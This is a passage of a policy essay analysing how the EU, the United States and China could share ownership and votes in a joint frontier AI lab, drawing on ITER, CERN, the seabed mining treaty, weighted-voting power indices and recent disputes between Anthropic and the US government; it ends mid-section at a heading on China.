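Governments have a say in a Joint Undertaking through its governing board. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a late draft of the gigafactory rules, gives half the votes on most gigafactory decisions to the Union, which the Commission represents. These decisions need the Union's votes plus those of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of the participating states' total population, so the Commission can block them but cannot pass them alone.

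Decisions about the public oversight of a particular gigafactory require 75% of all votes, and the draft divides the states' votes according to how much each has paid. If the Union again holds half the votes, a state that provides more than half of the national funding can block a decision by itself.

Under the Council of the European Union draft, the United States and China could not join EuroHPC, because members must be EU countries or countries associated with certain EU programmes. But EuroHPC itself may sign the cooperation agreements that let foreign companies into a gigafactory, so it could admit an American lab without a treaty.

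In 1994 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to conclude an antitrust agreement with the United States by itself, because that power belonged to the Council. A Joint Undertaking would probably have no more authority than the Commission. It could still deliver what the Union had promised in a treaty, as one already does for nuclear fusion.

### One seat in ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Euratom is legally separate from the EU but has the same 27 member countries and uses the EU's institutions. The European Commission represents Euratom on ITER's council, where France and Germany have no seats of their own.

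Euratom pays about 45.5% of ITER's construction cost, while each of the other six members pays about 9.1%. Euratom's share will fall to 34% once the reactor is running. Members contribute mostly in components. Fusion for Energy, a Joint Undertaking in Barcelona, orders Europe's components from manufacturers and delivers them to the site. National governments have no vote in ITER, but they sit on Fusion for Energy's board and can influence how Europe meets its commitments.

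On the ITER council, members' votes on ordinary decisions are weighted by their contributions. The most important decisions need unanimity, so China has the same veto as Europe, which pays five times as much.

The European governments still had to bargain, but only among themselves. Both France and Spain wanted to host the reactor, and Europe could not compete with Japan's rival site until November 2003, when EU ministers chose the French site and promised Spain the headquarters of the European agency as compensation. The dispute over money lasted longer. In 2010 the Commission reported that Europe's construction bill had risen from €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion, and the Council and Parliament took until December 2011 to agree on where to find an extra €1.3 billion for the next two years.

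An AI pool could copy this arrangement if Europe contributed computing time and money. The Union would hold the seat, and EuroHPC or a new Joint Undertaking would supply the chips. But the sums would be larger. The gigafactory draft caps the Union's regular contribution to EuroHPC at €4.12 billion, with some room for additions, whereas CFG estimates that a serious public lab would need €30 to €35 billion in its first three years.

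ITER is a weaker precedent for absorbing labs. No member had to close or hand over an existing fusion laboratory, and members share the technology the project produces. Euratom also had legal power over nearly everything it promised, which the European Union would not have over Mistral.

### Many seats at CERN

EU countries can also make a treaty among themselves or with outsiders, without the Union as a party, as long as the treaty respects EU law and does not cover a subject on which only the Union may act. A reluctant government can stay out but cannot stop the others. The Fiscal Compact, a 2012 treaty on national budgets, took effect once 12 of the 17 countries then using the euro had ratified it, although Britain and the Czech Republic had refused to sign.

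The drafters have to avoid making the agreement depend on any one country. The treaty creating Europe's Unified Patent Court required ratification by Germany, France and Britain, the three countries with the most patents. Britain left the EU, Germans challenged the treaty in their constitutional court, and the treaty did not take effect until June 2023, more than ten years after it was signed.

CERN has national members because it is older than the EU. Twelve states, including Britain, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, signed its convention in July 1953, and the convention took effect 15 months later. By 2025 CERN had 25 member states, with the EU only an observer. Each member state has one vote on the Council, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget.

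CFG rejects a new treaty organisation of this kind because it would take too long to set up. CERN took nearly five years from the first formal proposal, which is a long time in AI. But CFG admires the stability of CERN's funding, because members had to commit for at least seven years before they could withdraw.

National governments could not use a treaty like CERN's to exempt the lab from the AI Act or to give away the Union's share of EuroHPC's machines. CERN's rule of one vote per country would also have to change. In a lab with seven European governments, the United States and China, it would give the Europeans seven of the nine votes. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept that from partners without a frontier lab.

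### The route seven governments took

The launch of EFAI in December 2026 gives some evidence of what governments prefer. The Élysée describes it as an initiative of seven member states "with the European Commission", so the governments led and the Commission joined as a partner.

The seven countries have about 60% of the EU's population. They could block a Council decision, but passing one takes 15 countries with 65% of the population. They are also two short of the nine that EU law requires for "enhanced cooperation", in which some member states use the EU's institutions to go ahead without the rest. They needed neither a Council majority nor enhanced cooperation to set up a non-profit lab with private partners, and they did not have to wait for Spain, which hosts one of EuroHPC's largest supercomputers but is not among the founders.

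Starting small and adding members seems deliberate. The earlier Franco-German plan that CFG analysed was already open to other member states and to partners outside Europe.

But EFAI's founders did not have to promise anything to a rival power, so the launch is little evidence of how they would negotiate with Washington or Beijing. EFAI could also become a more conventional EU body, a Joint Undertaking, if the Commission proposed it and the Council agreed. Any computing time it receives from the Union's share of EuroHPC will be subject to rules that all 27 countries adopted.

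### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain would have to sign separately. It hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters and large offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a joint lab could recruit experienced frontier researchers more easily there than anywhere else in Europe. The British government can also ratify a treaty fairly quickly. It must normally lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days, but the House of Commons does not have to approve it, though it can delay ratification by objecting.

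If Britain relied on a European seat, it could lose its place, as it did in the ITER fusion project. After Brexit it could have stayed in ITER by joining Euratom's research programme as an associate, but in 2023 it chose to spend the money on a national fusion programme instead. It lost its part in ITER because it had never been a member in its own right. CFG wants to avoid this in AI by making Britain, Switzerland and Canada founding members of the European lab, with full voting rights. Britain already belongs to EuroHPC through its association with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

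The Netherlands has a strong reason to negotiate for itself because it controls ASML's export licences. EU law lets it add its own controls on security grounds, and it did so in 2023 after talks with the United States and Japan that did not include the EU. If a single European negotiator offered ASML's machines as part of a deal, the Netherlands would be giving up its best source of leverage for one vote among 27. It would probably demand a large concession first, such as a gigafactory or a veto over anything involving ASML.

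Other European countries can suffer from decisions the Dutch make alone. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers in Germany and elsewhere began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. A German minister could reasonably argue that the Netherlands should consult its neighbours before making decisions like this.

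### The case for one seat, and for several

Europe would bargain better through the Union if its main assets were shared. The Union can offer computing time and access to a market of 450 million people. If seven or eight governments negotiated separately, Washington and Beijing could play them off against one another, for example by promising the joint lab's European site to whichever country asked for least. A single EU seat would also be fairer to countries such as Portugal or Slovakia, which help pay for EuroHPC but have no lab or chip company to trade for a seat of their own.

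Having the Union sign would be simpler for the partners as well. They would have one body to complain to and one European vote to count, and they could hold the Union responsible if a European contribution did not arrive.

But the Union could be held responsible for things it cannot control. If a spy stole the joint lab's weights from a data centre in Poland, the Polish security services would have to investigate, and the Union could not give them orders. National governments also control the people and money a lab would need in a crisis. A minister can change an offer overnight, whereas the Union's negotiator may have to go back to the Council for new instructions. Several European seats would also let Britain join on the same footing as France.

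A single seat for the Union seems right for a deal in which Europe lends chips and money, because the Union owns part of what it would be lending. It would work badly for a deal that also involved military secrets, ASML's machines or the purchase of Mistral. In that case, the Union could sign an agreement on computing time while the governments concerned signed a second one on security and companies, much as it split its deal with Singapore. But the United States or China might insist that both take effect on the same day, and the lab's opening date would again depend on the slowest national parliament.

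## What "equal terms" could mean between unlike owners

Even if each side had someone who could sign on its behalf, the signatories would have to agree on what made their deal equal. They could choose among at least five measures.

| Measure | The terms are equal if |
|---|---|
| Votes per state | every state has the same number of votes |
| Market value | each side's share of the pool matches what its lab was worth |
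| Computing power | each side's share matches its computing power |
| Sacrifice | each side gives up its own independent frontier work |
| State control | each government has as much power over the merged lab as the others |

These measures conflict badly. As an illustration, imagine that the American side brings Anthropic into a pool, the Chinese side brings DeepSeek, and the Europeans bring EFAI, the public-private lab due to start in 2027. Three of the measures give percentages:

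| Measure | American side | Chinese side | European side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per state | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Market value | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Computing power (2025 estimate) | 79% | 16% | 5% |

An American negotiator could call 79% a concession because it is less than 97%, while a Chinese negotiator could call it more than twice the fair amount.

### Dividing by market value

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). TrendForce put DeepSeek's value in June at more than $50 billion. EFAI has about €1 billion, or $1.1 billion, in initial funding. The three figures add up to about $1.8 trillion, and Anthropic accounts for nearly all of it.

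These figures measure different things. Anthropic's is a stock market price, DeepSeek's comes from a private sale of mostly non-voting shares, and EFAI's is a budget, since a non-profit has no shares. If Europe contributed Mistral instead of EFAI, at Mistral's September 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion, the European share would grow more than tenfold but still be under 1%.

Market values also change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, so by the end of that first day the company had lost about $260 billion in market value, five times what DeepSeek was worth in June. In July a Chinese luggage maker disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That implied a value of 350.88 billion yuan (about $52 billion), according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. By October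 new investors were valuing DeepSeek at about $92 billion, which would raise the Chinese share of the pool from 3% to 5%.

A government could push up its side's share on purpose. If a Chinese state-owned company paid $10 billion for 1% of DeepSeek, the purchase would value DeepSeek at $1 trillion on paper, and the Chinese share of the pool would rise to 36%. The partners would need an appraiser they all trusted, or a valuation date before the talks began.

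### Dividing by computing power

The 79% comes from figures in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a joint lab for countries other than the United States and China. The paper puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Leaving out the rest of the world and rescaling gives 79%, 16% and 5%.

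Their estimate uses data on large chip clusters from Epoch AI, a research group, which cover only part of the world's chips. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch's data, warned that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are lower bounds. A chart in the *Blueprint* shows the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

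The newer estimates agree that the United States has over 70% of the world's AI computing power, but they differ on China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Including those chips would raise the Chinese share to 7% or 8%.

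Epoch published another estimate in October 2026, using customs records and domestic production data. It found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

China also looks stronger if we measure by electricity use instead of performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China about 5% of the world total by performance and 11.5% by gigawatts, so Beijing would have good reason to ask for gigawatts as the measure.

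| Estimate | What it measures | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Known clusters, by location | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips, by owner | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | not given |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips, by final location | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| Europe 2031 | Gigawatts | not given | 11.5% | about 5% |

The October estimate is the most recent and suits the example best. With Europe at 5%, it rescales to 83, 11 and 6.

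But these shares are for countries, not labs. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their computing power, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier labs. If Washington claimed 83% of the votes, most of the chips behind that claim would belong to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which might not lend them to the pool. The partners could avoid this by counting only the chips each side hands over. The American side might then hand over only as many as the Chinese side and keep the rest for its other labs.

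Other members would prefer other measures, such as talent. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A pool that allocated votes by talent would divide power quite differently.

### How a share of the votes becomes power

In a weighted vote, members can hold different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes if its supporters' votes reach a threshold. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) works this way. Its usual threshold is 50%, but some important decisions need 85% (Petróczy 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*).

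If the American side has 79 of the pool's 100 votes and the other two members have 16 and 5, the American side can pass any proposal alone under either a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. With an 80% threshold, it needs the support of one other member, and either is enough.

The Banzhaf index measures this. In every combination of members that could pass a proposal, each member whose departure would make the proposal fail gets a mark. A member's power is its share of all the marks.

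With an 80% threshold, three combinations can pass a proposal: the Americans and Chinese with 95 votes, the Americans and Europeans with 84, and all three with 100. The American side gets a mark in each combination. The Chinese and European sides each get one mark, for the combination in which they are the Americans' only partner. The American side therefore has three of the five marks, or 60% of the power, and the others have 20% each.

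| Votes needed | American power | Chinese power | European power |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half, or two-thirds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 85% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All of them | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If decisions need 80% of the votes, Europe has as much power as China with less than a third as many votes. At 85% it has none, because the American and European shares, 79% and 5%, total only 84%. Luxembourg had no power either in the council of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, from 1958 to 1972. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes, and every other country had an even number of them, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

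China's 16% is just as powerless under a majority rule. The lawyer John Banzhaf, for whom the index is named, took up a similar case in the 1960s. Teaching notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham describe the board of Nassau County, New York, where six districts had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and a motion needed 58. Any two of the three largest districts could pass a motion, so the district with 21 votes, 18% of the total, could never change the outcome.

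Small changes in the estimates can also have large effects. With weights of 83, 11 and 6, the American side reaches the 80% threshold alone, and its power rises from 60% to 100%. Europe 2031 expects the American share of the world's computing power, in gigawatts, to be a little under 70% by 2031, at which point the American side would need a partner again. If the pool updated its votes every year, control of the lab could depend on how statisticians estimate smuggling.

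Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, likewise found that power in the IMF is sensitive to the threshold. Petróczy calculated that a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring the power of the IMF's 191 members closest to their shares of the vote. A pool of three has far fewer options, because the table already lists every possible division of power, apart from changes in which member holds which share. If the members hold 79%, 16% and 5% of the votes, the closest division of power is 60%, 20% and 20%.

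Negotiators should therefore bargain over the voting threshold as much as over the shares. Under a majority rule, the 52% of the votes that William MacAskill has proposed for the United States would give it as much control as 97%.

One vote per state gives each member a third of the power, whether a decision needs two votes or three. If two votes were enough, the United States and Europe could outvote China, and China and Europe could outvote the United States. If all three had to agree, no member could be outvoted, but any one government could stop the lab from training its next model.

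### Who would cast the votes

Each side has so far voted as one, but each has owners with different interests. Suppose the pool gave its shares to the labs' existing owners in proportion to market value, with one vote per share. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, would have about 14% of the pool's votes, five times as many as all of DeepSeek's owners combined. Amazon cannot vote on general matters at Anthropic today, so the merger would give it new voting power.

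Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share that gives them a majority of the votes, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The co-founders, rather than thousands of small investors, would therefore decide the American vote, and no merger can pass without them. They would lose their majority in such a pool, so they would probably ask to keep their special share.

| Lab | Who profits | Who votes | How governments can influence the voters |
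|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stock market investors, Amazon, Google, founders, staff | Mainly the co-founders; a trust elects most directors | Contracts, export licences, political pressure |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng and Chinese investors | Mainly Liang; a national fund has about 0.4% | Approvals, chips, travel bans, party channels |
| EFAI | Nobody, as a non-profit | Depends on its founding documents | Public computing time and possibly board seats |

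If the governments wanted their own ministries to vote instead, the US government would first have to acquire Anthropic's votes, while the Chinese government might just tell Liang how to cast his.

### Why each capital might distrust an even split

Suppose the United States and China left Europe out and split the pool's shares evenly. The Chinese half votes as a block, while ten American investors hold 5% each. The Chinese block can pass a proposal with the support of any one American investor, but the Americans cannot pass anything without the block, even if all ten agree. The Chinese block has 99% of the voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index.

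That number is too high for a real dispute. The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but American investors might well vote together against Beijing. If they did, each half could block the other, so they would have equal power. The result can also depend on which index is used. Petróczy gives the example of a shareholder with 20% of the votes and 100 small shareholders who divide the rest equally. The large shareholder has 74% of the power on the Banzhaf index, but only about 25% on the Shapley-Shubik index, which is based on the order in which members join a coalition.

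Washington would have reason to worry even if the Americans voted together. Beijing could influence the Chinese half of the votes through Liang, but Washington would have no guaranteed influence over the American half, which Anthropic's founders could vote however they liked. Washington could therefore see equal shares for the companies as a gain for Beijing, even if Anthropic's founders thought the deal was fair.

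Beijing doubts that the American labs are so independent. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that Chinese analysts cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic was willing to support lawful national-security work, but not mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to these limits. The analysts concluded that Washington will override a company's values once AI becomes strategically vital. They also pointed to the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency (NSA).

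Triolo lists other ties that Beijing could notice. A former NSA director joined OpenAI's board. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for labs to give the US government access to new models 30 days before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction.

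The Pentagon dispute is weak evidence for Beijing's view, since it also shows an American lab publicly refusing its government. The Fable 5 case is better evidence, because Washington held back a model that its developer considered ready, even though it owned no part of the company. A Chinese partner would reasonably ask whether Washington could also hold back the pool's models.

Goldstein and Salib want the two governments to have equal control over the joint lab's governance. That equality would have to cover each government's power over the staff and the chips as well as its board seats. Beijing could call its engineers home, and Washington could stop Nvidia from supplying the lab. Each government would have to give up these powers, or both would have to agree that a threat to the staff roughly cancels out a threat to the chips.

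### What each side would give up

Under equal sacrifice, the partners would not have to value the labs, but they would still have to decide what to count as a sacrifice. If each gave up one lab, the United States would still have OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and China would still have Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and others. Europe would give up no frontier work, because EFAI is not a frontier lab.

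They could count computing power instead. On the 2025 estimate, if each side gave up chips equal to 5% of the world's total, the United States would lose a fifteenth of its computing power, China would lose a third, and Europe would lose all of its. If each gave up half of its chips, the United States would still have five times as much computing power as China.

Under the strictest version of equal terms, every side would end all independent frontier work. Although each would make the same promise, the Americans would give up their lead, the Chinese their chance of catching up, and the Europeans their ambition to do such work. President Trump refused to "integrate" with China on AI because he thought the United States was far ahead, so he would be unlikely to accept this as an equal exchange.

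### Whether matching owners would close the gap

Market value and computing power measure strength, so the gap between the labs might remain even if they had the same kind of owners. If DeepSeek adopted Anthropic's share classes and listed in New York, it would still be a Chinese company subject to American chip restrictions. Different shareholders also would not increase the output of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

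Ordinary DeepSeek shares open to foreign buyers would probably sell for more than the restricted shares that most of its outside investors hold. But DeepSeek would have to be worth 19 times its October value to match Anthropic's first-day value. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This difference in sales probably accounts for most of the gap in value.

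If instead the two labs were equally strong but kept their present owners, they could split the pool evenly by value or by computing power, and each would give up about as much as the other. But Beijing would still have powers over the Chinese lab's founder and engineers that Washington lacks over Anthropic's, so the two governments would not have equal control.

The gap in strength results partly from this difference in control. Washington restricts chip sales to China partly because it fears that the Chinese armed forces will benefit from whatever Chinese companies buy. If Beijing could convincingly give up its power over DeepSeek, Washington would have less reason to keep chips from it, and DeepSeek might become a stronger partner. Selling the state's mostly non-voting 5% of DeepSeek would not have that effect.

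## When a government cannot deliver its labs

After two governments agree on how to divide a joint lab, each must still get its own side to accept the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. A head of government bargains with foreign counterparts but also needs the support of legislators, officials and interest groups at home. These groups may reject an offer that makes sense in the international talks.

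A government's win-set is the set of deals that could win consent at home. Putnam calls this consent "ratification", which includes more than a vote in parliament. If a debtor country's government agrees to spending cuts and its trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. In this sense, OpenAI's staff would have to ratify a merger with a Chinese lab, because they could leave, as nearly all of them threatened to do in 2023.

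A government's defection from an agreement is voluntary when it could keep its promise but chooses not to, and involuntary when domestic actors block something it promised in good faith. In 1969 Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, promised President Nixon that Japan would limit textile exports to the United States, but he could not get Japanese textile makers to agree. The dispute lasted until 1971, when Washington threatened import quotas and Tokyo funded a large relief programme for the industry.

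That relief programme was a side payment, an inducement for someone whose consent a deal needs. Putnam stresses that who receives a side payment matters more than its size. When President Carter needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the Panama Canal treaties in 1978, he offered public works projects to wavering senators. The same projects would have won him no votes in the states of senators who had already decided.

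### A worked example

Suppose the only open question is China's share of the votes in a joint lab. Beijing needs at least 30%. The White House would accept up to 45%, and enough senators to ratify a treaty would accept up to 35%. The American labs' owners would accept no more than 25%.

| Who must agree | Possible Chinese share | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing and the White House | 30% to 45% | 37.5% |
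| Beijing, the White House and the Senate | 30% to 35% | 32.5% |
| All three and the owners | None | None |
| All four, if compensation moves the owners to 32% | 30% to 32% | 31% |

The two governments could easily agree, and the Senate would accept some of the deals open to them. But the owners' limit is five percentage points below the least that Beijing would accept, so no deal would satisfy both. If the White House signed at 33% and hoped that the owners would later accept it, it would risk an involuntary defection.

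Compensation can reopen the talks. If the owners want $20 billion for each point above 25%, bringing them to 30% would cost $100 billion, and bringing them to 35% would cost $200 billion. Paying more would be pointless because the Senate would reject a share above 35%. The White House would prefer to pay only enough to reach 30% or slightly more, since that deal costs the least and gives China the fewest votes. Beijing might offer to pay for the remaining points, but the Senate could lower its limit if news broke that China was paying American shareholders.

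In practice, no single price would win over all of a lab's owners. At Anthropic, no merger can pass without the approval of the co-founders, who have pledged to give away most of their wealth. If they opposed a merger on safety grounds, paying the other shareholders $100 billion would not get it approved. The co-founders might instead accept a non-financial concession, such as a say over when the joint lab releases a model.

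The limits also depend on what happens without a deal. Putnam points out that people who lose little from a failed negotiation have smaller win-sets. Anthropic's owners are doing very well without a Chinese partner. A serious AI accident, or a Chinese model that overtook Anthropic's, could make them more willing to accept a Chinese partner.

### Whether tied hands help

In the example, the Senate takes options away from the White House but moves the midpoint from 37.5% to 32.5%, which is better for the American side. The economist Thomas Schelling described this effect in 1960, in which a negotiator who visibly cannot make a concession may force the other side to make it. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

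Schelling's claim has held up only under certain conditions. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) mathematically models negotiations in which both sides face constraints at home. In the model, a tightly constrained negotiator does better than an unconstrained one if the other side's constraint is low or moderate, but the opposite can happen when the negotiators lack full information.

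In talks about a joint lab, an American negotiator would want to tell Beijing that the owners would never go above 30%, whether or not this was true. Beijing would have little information to check the claim against, so it might suspect a bluff and hold out for 34%. The talks could then fail even though both sides would have accepted 30%. Putnam adds that a government that doubts its partner can deliver will ask for better terms to make up for the risk, and may pretend to have doubts to get them.

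Whether division at home helps a negotiator also depends on the subject. In a formal model by Macartan Humphreys, a political scientist at Columbia University, negotiators gain from division at home on matters where they disagree, and from unity at home on matters where they agree. Washington and Beijing would disagree about votes, but both would want to protect the joint lab's weights from theft. A quarrel in Congress over China's share might therefore help the American negotiator, while a quarrel over security would hurt both sides.

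The evidence from real negotiations is harder to interpret. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors studied trade talks between the United States and the European Union, and credited the EU's frequent successes to the institutional arrangements that bind its negotiators. But the EU's partners might have made concessions anyway, because it is one of the world's largest markets.

American negotiators could therefore gain by pointing to the labs' owners as a limit on what they can offer, if Beijing believed that the limit was real and that the owners would accept some deal.

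### The seabed mining company

Governments have tried before to make private companies share advanced technology with an international venture. Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. By the 1970s several groups of mostly Western companies were developing machines to collect them. Developing countries argued that these minerals belonged to all of humanity because they lay outside any country's waters.

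The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments finished negotiating in 1982, provided for an International Seabed Authority in Jamaica and an international mining company called the Enterprise. A private company that wanted a mining site would have to survey an area large enough for two sites. The Authority would give the company one half and reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country.

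The company would also have to sell the Enterprise its mining technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Member governments would lend half the money for the Enterprise's first mine and guarantee its borrowing for the rest. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Three-quarters of the members could later change the mining rules, even for countries that objected.

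American mining companies fought the technology clause. The US government was divided. Putnam notes that the Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. By 1980 President Carter's negotiators had accepted most of the draft, but President Reagan ordered a review soon after he took office. In January 1982 he demanded several changes, including an end to compulsory technology transfer. He did not get enough of them, and in April the United States voted against the convention, which passed by 130 votes to four. Britain and West Germany abstained and did not sign it either.

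The United States had not yet signed, and its new president agreed with the companies, so this was not an involuntary defection. But foreign governments that had spent years bargaining with Carter's team still ended up without the Americans.

The United States then licensed seabed miners under its own law. Nobody began commercial mining, because metal prices were low. In November 1993 the convention received its sixtieth ratification, so it would take effect a year later. Nearly all the countries that had ratified it were developing countries, and they faced paying for the Authority without most of the rich countries.

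They gave way in an agreement of July 1994, under which the Enterprise must buy technology on the open market or get it through joint ventures. Governments no longer have to finance its mines, and the production limits are gone. The United States would have a guaranteed seat on the Authority's council if it joined, and could block most decisions with the support of two other countries in its group of four. Germany joined in 1994 and Britain in 1997.

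The United States signed the 1994 agreement, and President Clinton asked the Senate to approve it together with the convention. A Senate committee recommended approval in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators said they were opposed, the minimum needed to defeat a treaty. By 2025 the United States had still not joined, and the Enterprise had never mined anything.

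The 1994 changes won over the British and German governments by removing most of what the companies would have had to share. A joint AI lab could face the same choice. Owners would resist a treaty that forced labs to hand over their weights and research, but without that requirement the joint lab might have little to work with.

Frontier labs would probably resist harder than the miners did, because they would be giving up products that already earn them billions, whereas the miners were protecting a business that did not yet exist. But China could offer American labs a real exchange, since it has strong AI researchers and models of its own, while the developing countries had little seabed technology to offer the miners.

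### What American labs have accepted and refused

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, shows what American labs will agree to without a law. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised internal safety controls, audits and board oversight, but gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted on December 3.

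| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check that the company is keeping its promises |

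The companies have no deadline for finishing the audits. President Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In October the task force overseeing the Accord warned companies that late incident reports would "not be tolerated", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

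Nobody can judge compliance until the deadlines pass. So far the Accord shows that labs will cooperate with requests that cost them little. An auditor's fee is trivial for a company like Google, whereas a lab that gave its best model to a competitor could lose its business. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the labs' computing power, have not signed the Accord, and a joint lab would need their cooperation too.

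Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a lab refuses its government's terms. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

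Courts have since split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

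On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

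Whatever the court decides, the Pentagon has won only the right to stop using Claude and has not made Anthropic supply a model without the limits. Anthropic lost the appeal and still listed on the stock market eight weeks later. A lab with many other customers can afford to refuse a government contract, and it could refuse a merger too unless Washington had a stronger threat.

Washington had a stronger threat in June 2026, and Anthropic complied within days. At the start of that month, the labs had welcomed President Trump's voluntary review of new models (Fortune, 2026). The review gave the government no authority to block a launch. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, *US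 order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Anthropic said officials had given it no specific details of their security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026).

Anthropic probably obeyed the Commerce Department but not the Pentagon because deliberately breaking export controls is a crime, while rejecting a customer's terms means losing the customer. But export controls would not help Washington deliver a lab to a joint project, because they work by keeping foreigners out and the project would include Chinese engineers. To let those engineers in, the Commerce Department would have to license the kind of access it cut off in June.

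Some lab leaders want the government to have more power over them. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training runs. He also wanted labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A lab that already wants to be careful would benefit from such a law because its competitors would have to be careful too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

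With a law like this, Washington could promise Beijing that American labs would not train certain models, and could enforce that promise. It still could not promise a merger. Congress could pass a separate law to take over a lab without its owners' agreement, but the Constitution would require the government to pay them "just compensation", and a court would set the price. Washington could therefore halt frontier development much more easily than it could bring OpenAI into a merger.

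### Who has to agree in China

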